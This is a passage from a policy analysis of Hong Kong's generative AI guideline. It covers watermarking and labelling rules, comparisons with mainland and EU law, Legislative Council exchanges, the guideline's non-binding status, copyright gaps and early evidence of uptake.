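The Digital Policy Office recommends "irremovable watermarks or embedded codes" for high-risk content such as deepfakes, images of identity documents, and financial materials. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal within the content itself. It is harder to remove than metadata, which is information attached to a file that a screenshot usually does not copy.

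Research on images suggests that "irremovable" is too high a standard. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues defeated four kinds of hidden watermark that make small changes to pixels, by adding random noise to the images and then reconstructing them with AI. Watermarks that alter an image's broader structure were harder to remove. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner then attacked those as well in *UnMarker* (2025), without knowing which scheme had marked the image, and cut the best detection rate to 43%. Newer schemes may do better, but a developer can't honestly promise that a watermark will survive every future attack.

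A forger may not need to remove a watermark, because anyone who runs an open model on a private computer can choose one that adds no watermark or switch the feature off. Watermarks are still worth having, because many people who share a fake won't bother to remove the mark, and honest users benefit from a reliable label. The Guideline should have asked for marks that are hard to remove. The PCPD (2026) points out that the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO), Hong Kong's data protection statute, already covers the use of personal data to make a deepfake, so removing the watermark doesn't exempt it from the law.

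### The mainland's rules and the July 2026 reply

The guideline's reference list includes technical standards and two sets of mainland Chinese rules, one on generative AI services and one on labelling. DLA Piper said in April 2025 that the guideline's advice to providers on illegal or inappropriate output was in line with the mainland regime. The mainland's Interim Measures of 2023 also make providers responsible for what their services generate but, unlike the guideline, they are binding. They treat the provider as the producer of the content and require it to stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities. They also ban specific political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, whereas the guideline leaves "inappropriate" undefined.

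The mainland rules on labelling are far more detailed. Hogan Lovells (2025) describe two layers: explicit labels that people can see or hear, in positions that depend on the type of content, and implicit labels in the file's metadata that record its source. App stores must check an app's labelling materials, and providers must explain the labels in their user agreements. The rules also forbid people to delete or forge labels maliciously. This is more realistic than asking for an irremovable mark, because it doesn't depend on labels being impossible to remove. Enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling requirements, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The EU's rules are also binding, and have required machine-readable marks on synthetic content since August 2026 (藍骨, *歐盟 AI 內容標示規則生效 Deepfake 與公共議題內容須明確申報*, 2026).

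Hong Kong has not followed either of them. In July 2026, the legislator Michelle Tang asked whether the government would pass a labelling law. Sun Dong, the technology secretary, cited the guideline's advice that users should label AI content and promised to keep the document up to date, but did not commit to legislating. The written answer, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, doesn't rule out a law. A working group is looking for gaps in existing legislation, and a subcommittee of the Law Reform Commission is studying crimes committed using computers, which may include deepfake offences.

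Sun cited only the advice to users and left out the irremovable watermarks and the labelling duties of developers and providers. Sun's answer is also hard to reconcile with the appendix to Version 1.1, which lists "mandating clear labelling and traceability" among the measures in strategies that Hong Kong was "actively formulating". Seven months later, the government had not announced such a mandate.

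When Tang asked about blackmail using deepfakes, the Hong Kong Government replied that police had received 2,143 blackmail reports between January 2025 and May 2026 but did not record how many involved AI.

### Advice for nine sectors

The appendix adds a paragraph each for finance, healthcare, law, education, journalism, tourism, retail, logistics and industry. The finance paragraph combines its sources loosely. It first recommends that generative AI be opt-in for customers where possible, then cites an HKMA circular of August 2024 under which banks should let customers opt out. A customer who ignores the bank's message would stay with a human under the first approach but be sent to the AI under the second.

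The circular applies during the early stage of a bank's customer-facing use, and only as far as practicable. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should let customers ask for a review of the AI's decisions. Shen reported in *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias* that the HKMA also wanted boards to be accountable for those decisions. The practical course for a bank is to treat the regulator's opt-out as the minimum and the drafters' opt-in as a more cautious option. The HKMA has since announced a broader framework for accountable, resilient and trustworthy AI in banking. 赵 (2026) mentions human oversight in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, but no change to the opt-out.

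The guideline gives firmer advice on healthcare. Licensed professionals should review any AI-assisted diagnosis, and providers should obtain explicit consent before collecting sensitive data. Providers also shouldn't reuse health data for insurance or job recommendations, so the recruitment firm shouldn't buy clinic records to predict which applicants will take sick leave.

The Guideline has no paragraph on recruitment. Its closest advice is a line under finance that "all potential candidates should have an equal opportunity to be recommended", with safeguards against human manipulation. "Candidates" here presumably means financial products. If the recruitment firm applied the rule to people, it could mean that the tool ignores irrelevant traits, that equally qualified people score equally, or that employers can't pay to adjust the weights. It couldn't mean that every applicant gets the same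 chance of an interview, since a screening tool exists to distinguish between them. The firm would have to choose a meaning, and the hotel should ask which one it chose.

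## Does anyone have to follow it, and how has it been received?

Nobody has to follow the guideline itself. It is soft law, meaning official guidance without legal penalties, so the recruitment firm could skip its annual audit and no regulator could fine it for that. But much of the text repeats duties from existing statutes, which the firm must follow regardless of the guideline.

In Version 1.1, the Digital Policy Office uses "must" both for providers' legal duty to comply with the PDPO and for its advice that limited-risk systems undergo annual audits. The tier table also lists "full prohibition" and "legal liability" for the riskiest systems, though a guideline can't ban a product or make its developer liable. Somebody who built a tool for subliminal manipulation would be liable only if the tool or its use broke a law, such as the law on fraud. The table makes most sense as a proposal,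 since the drafters introduce the tiers as part of a "proposed AI governance framework".

### Which demands have law behind them?

Hong Kong has no dedicated AI statute. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, its laws on data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and cybersecurity apply to AI by default. The table sorts some of the guideline's demands accordingly.

| Subject | Binding law | Advice alone |
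|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The PDPO's rules on collection, use and security | An opt-out from model training; federated learning |
| Copyright | The Copyright Ordinance | Disclosure of training data sources |
| Discrimination | Ordinances on sex, disability, family status and race | Avoiding bias by age, income or lifestyle |
| Crime | Laws on fraud, hacking and obscene material, among others | Irremovable watermarks; filters on user inputs |
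| Finance | Licensing and conduct rules, which regulators explain in circulars | Asking customers to opt in to generative AI |
| Risk tiers | None specific to the tiers | Conformity assessments, annual audits, self-certification |

The Guideline's advice on personal data is closest to the law, but sometimes goes further. Under the Guideline, for instance, providers should obtain explicit consent from users, whereas the PDPO mostly requires an organisation to tell people why it is collecting their data and to get consent before using it for a new purpose. The PCPD can order an organisation to correct a breach of the PDPO, and disobeying the order is an offence.

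Discrimination law leaves a larger gap. If the CV tool marked down women, the hotel could face a claim under the Sex Discrimination Ordinance. If it marked down everyone over fifty, it would go against the guideline's fairness principle, but Hong Kong has no ordinance against age discrimination.

Criminal law mostly applies regardless of the tools an offender uses. Lillian Cheong, then acting technology secretary, told legislators in March 2026 that existing ordinances cover the release of indecent photos whether or not AI produced them. Her answer, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ6*, is less definite about using AI to produce such images. The Law Reform Commission's subcommittee on computer crime is studying that issue and will consult the public.

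Financial firms are the least free to treat official guidance as optional, because the regulators that issue it also supervise them. HSF Kramer reports that in November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission set out what it expects of licensed firms that use generative language models, including senior-level responsibility and checks on outside suppliers. The HKMA has also used its authority to speed up adoption, requiring banks' boards in March 2026 to endorse, within six months, a plan identifying opportunities to use technology in their business.

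### The missing copyright exception

Hong Kong's current copyright law may be stricter than the government wants. Training a model usually involves copying works, and the law has no specific exception for this. In July 2024 the government began a two-month consultation on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The exception would allow reasonable use of copyright works for this purpose, including AI training, without a licence from their owners.

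The government told the Legislative Council in February 2025 that the exception was necessary, and aimed to introduce a bill by mid-2025. HSF Kramer, whose overview covers events up to March 2026, report no announcement since. A developer therefore can't rely on the proposed exception yet, and needs a licence or some other defence.

The law on AI output is more settled. HSF Kramer write that the Copyright Ordinance already protects AI-generated works. The guideline is more cautious about who owns them, partly because ownership rules vary between countries.

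### The drafters' case for soft law

The appendix to Version 1.1 contains several arguments for non-binding rules. One is that other governments use them. The drafters cite Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, and conclude that these frameworks "demonstrate" that voluntary guidelines can work. That doesn't follow, because the drafters only describe what the documents cover and offer no evidence of how companies in either country responded.

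Their argument from existing law is better. Hong Kong already has statutes and regulators for many of the harms in question, and officials can revise a guideline much faster than legislators can amend an ordinance. However, the Digital Policy Office goes as far as calling the PDPO "sufficient" to address privacy disputes over AI. The best evidence for this is probably the PCPD's checks on 60 organisations in February 2025, which found no breach of the ordinance. But finding no breach can't show that the ordinance covers every problem. In December 2026 the government announced 18 measures to deal with leaks of personal data (陳, 2026, *港府公佈多項措施提升AI競爭力及私隱保障*), so officials evidently think that data protection in general needs more work.

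The drafters also warn that excessive regulation could make Hong Kong less attractive to investors. For some risky applications, they prefer industry self-regulation or sandboxes, where companies test products under controlled conditions. The HKMA opened a generative AI sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-backed technology park. In March 2026, the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions joined an expanded version.

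This is a sensible way to test a bank's chatbot, but it depends on a regulator that already supervises the bank. The recruitment firm has no equivalent supervisor, so we wouldn't learn much about how to govern its CV tool from the success of sandboxes in finance.

The Digital Policy Office (2026) said in an April speech that the government prefers a flexible, risk-based framework to "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation". Binding rules can also vary with risk, as they do in the EU's AI Act.

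### What lawyers made of it

Law firms have mostly summarised the guideline, and their brief comments on it are favourable. DLA Piper describe a "business-centric and light-touch" approach that makes Hong Kong friendly to investors, and they expect more soft law, self-regulation and sandboxes. Hauzen call the document a "useful first step". ONC Lawyers recommend it as a basis for companies' internal policies and risk assessments, but say it needs ongoing evaluation to remain effective.

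Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner are a little more reserved. They accept that soft law can balance innovation with compliance, but say it remains to be seen whether Hong Kong will need new or revised statutes as AI matures. They don't say which statutes or what might trigger the change.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's comment about supporting innovation and compliance "in a balanced manner" matches a phrase in Version 1.1 almost exactly, and since the firm wrote in May 2025, the phrase presumably comes from the April edition. DLA Piper's forecast also closely follows the appendix. The firms were writing for clients who wanted to know what the document contained, and advice to review AI policies is partly an advertisement for legal services. None of the four firms applies the guideline to an actual product. A small developer or an academic critic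 might judge it very differently.

Wu and Fu, two lawyers at the firm YYC Legal, argued in *Hong Kong's emerging AI governance framework* (2026) that companies should treat Hong Kong's AI framework, including the guideline, as a benchmark. They think it is increasingly likely to shape what regulators, business partners and "possibly courts" regard as reasonable conduct.

This could plausibly happen through a contract or a negligence case. The hotel could write the guideline's audits into its contract with the recruitment firm, which would then be contractually required to carry them out. In a negligence case, a judge has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a claimant could cite the guideline as evidence of what a careful company does. The judge wouldn't have to accept it, and the vague passages would be easy to dispute.

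Wu and Fu cite no judgment or regulatory decision in which the guideline has had this effect. The nearest support comes from the PCPD's checks on the 60 organisations, which also examined how far they had adopted a voluntary AI framework. That is a clear case of a regulator assessing organisations against soft law. But the PCPD wrote that framework and enforces the statute behind it, while the Digital Policy Office has no comparable statute to enforce. The checks also took place before the guideline existed.

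An older case suggests that courts can handle much of a dispute over automated output without AI guidance. The businessman Albert Yeung sued Google because its automatic search suggestions linked his name to criminal activity. In 2014 the Court of First Instance let the claim proceed, finding it arguable that Google had published the suggestions and wasn't merely a passive carrier. HSF Kramer know of no reported appeal decision that finally settled the case. It concerned a search engine, but someone whom the CV tool falsely described as a thief might try a similar argument under ordinary defamation law, regardless of whom the guideline makes responsible for accuracy.

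### Questions in the Legislative Council

On 25 March 2026, the legislator Sunny Tan cited reports that overseas chatbots had induced users to kill themselves or break the law. Tan asked whether the government had assessed how effective the guideline and the Ethical AI Framework were in preventing this.

Sun Dong, the technology secretary, didn't answer directly. In his written reply, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ13*, he described what the two documents recommend and noted that both were updated in December 2025. He mentioned no finished or planned assessment. One may exist inside the government, but a minister with favourable results would surely have mentioned them.

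The guideline would also be a weak safeguard against the harm Tan described. In Version 1.1, the Digital Policy Office warns that harmful content could lead teenagers to harm themselves, and asks providers to strengthen risk warnings on services for minors. But the guideline contains no advice on what a chatbot should do when a user starts talking about suicide, so a provider could follow every recommendation and still have no plan for that conversation.

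Tan also asked how the government would get overseas providers to take notice of its guidance. Sun said that they "may refer to" it, and that any provider extending its business to Hong Kong must obey the city's laws. Sun didn't explain how the authorities would deal with chatbots that people in Hong Kong can use but whose operators have no business there.

Other legislators have pressed for firmer rules. A week before Tan's question, Elizabeth Quat asked about a law on AI-generated content and about certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Cheong replied that the government had not yet decided whether to legislate on individual issues. The Legislative Council's *Background brief on the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) lists similar concerns that members raised in June, including gaps in regulation and the security of AI agents.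 Officials again cited the guideline and promised to update it when necessary.

Officials have cited the guideline in response to very different questions. In April, Michelle Tang asked for security rules on AI agents after one nicknamed "lobster" became a craze on the mainland. Sun's reply, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ19*, mentions the guideline, but its useful advice, that organisations should isolate an agent from other systems and manage its credentials carefully, comes from elsewhere. In May, the Deputy Secretary for Justice, Cheung Kwok-kwan, cited the guideline when a legislator asked about ethical rules for legal technology, in the Hong Kong government's *Building AI foundational large model for legal sector in Greater Bay Area*. Some of this is natural because the guideline is the government's main document on generative AI, but officials can cite a general guideline in almost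 any answer about AI without showing that it solves the problem.

Sun told Tommy Chung in July 2026 that the guideline is "applicable within the Government" and a reference for everyone else. Even within the government, the strict rules come from a separate adoption guide of February 2026, which Sun described in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ8*. Civil servants must verify AI output against official or trusted sources and may not enter confidential or personal data into external AI platforms. These instructions are shorter and clearer than most of the guideline, perhaps because the government can give its own staff orders.

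### Is anyone using it?

Officials have published figures on activity, but these figures don't show whether the guideline has changed what companies do. The most detailed cover a workplace programme on safe AI run by the Digital Policy Office and the Hong Kong Internet Registration Corporation. *立會九題：政府推計劃助企業安全用AI* (陳, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the programme had recorded about 14,000 attendances at free training, generated about 1,200 templates for company AI policies and provided 150 places for individual advice.

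Those numbers are respectable for a city of small businesses, but they measure early steps. The same person may attend several sessions, and a manager may generate a policy and never show it to the staff. It is also unclear from the totals how much of the training draws on the guideline. A follow-up survey on the 1,200 policies would be more informative, especially if it covered whether employees had stopped pasting client data into public chatbots.

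Figures on the spread of AI are even less relevant. *金融服務業AI應用報告出爐 九成機構已用或計劃用GenAI* (陳, 2026) reports on a study by a Hong Kong monetary research centre, which found that 90% of financial institutions use generative AI or plan to, and that regulatory compliance remains a challenge. Banks would probably have adopted the technology without the guideline, and the rules they find difficult are more likely to come from their own regulators.

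The Social Welfare Department lists the guideline among AI resources for non-governmental organisations, which is some evidence that it circulates. A charity with no technical staff might well find it there, though the guideline's list of points for an internal policy would be more useful to it than what it says about the four developer teams.

Hong Kong recorded 15,877 cybersecurity incidents in 2025, 27% more than the year before, a figure the Digital Policy Office quoted in its April speech. The guideline came out that year, but the increase is not good evidence against it, because the count covers far more than generative AI and doesn't show how many incidents there would have been without the guideline.

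### Measures since the guideline

The Department of Justice's review of legislation starts from the statutes and largely bypasses the guideline. Under the plan in place since a steering committee met in March 2026, each government department is to look for gaps in the laws it manages and then consider new legislation or administrative measures. The review could eventually give some of the guideline's advice legal force.

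The PCPD has filled part of a gap on AI agents. In August 2026 it issued nine recommendations and warned that agents pose greater privacy risks than traditional AI, including data leaks and hacking (陳, 2026, *代理式AI風險高 私隱公署籲勿過度蒐集個資*). The recommendations help a company whose agent handles customer records, but they don't settle who is responsible if an agent orders the wrong goods, a mistake that may not involve personal data.

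The guideline also lacks anyone to carry out its assessments. The new Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute may help, since Cheong said in March that it would offer safety assessments and a secure environment for compliance testing. It was due to begin full operation in the second half of 2026. The government hasn't made the institute's tests compulsory, so a developer with a doubtful product could choose not to use them.

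In practice, banks will look to their supervisor, the HKMA, before the guideline. The Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said in March that work had begun on new AI governance frameworks, including for financial services (China Daily, 2026). The HKMA's framework for banks followed in October and overlaps with the guideline.

The Chief Executive's annual Policy Address of September 2026 is broader, setting out seven lines of work on AI risk, including crime, the protection of minors and liability for accidents. On 20 November, the Chief Secretary, Chan Kwok-ki, chaired the first meeting of a group to coordinate this work. *AI風險管治工作組首次會議召開* (陳, 2026) reports that the group's agenda also includes AI's effects on employment, on which the guideline offers no advice. The group will study systems for managing and regulating AI risks, according to 东方财富网's *香港召开AI风险管治统筹工作组首次会议* (2026), so it may go well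 beyond voluntary guidance.

John Lee promised to require declarations for AI products that the government buys, and these offer the most direct way to build on the guideline. According to the Digital Policy Office, he said the government would share its experience in a more standardised form if the scheme worked well. He didn't say whether suppliers would have to declare that they follow the guideline. If suppliers must do so, companies that want government contracts will have a commercial reason to carry out the audits they can otherwise skip.
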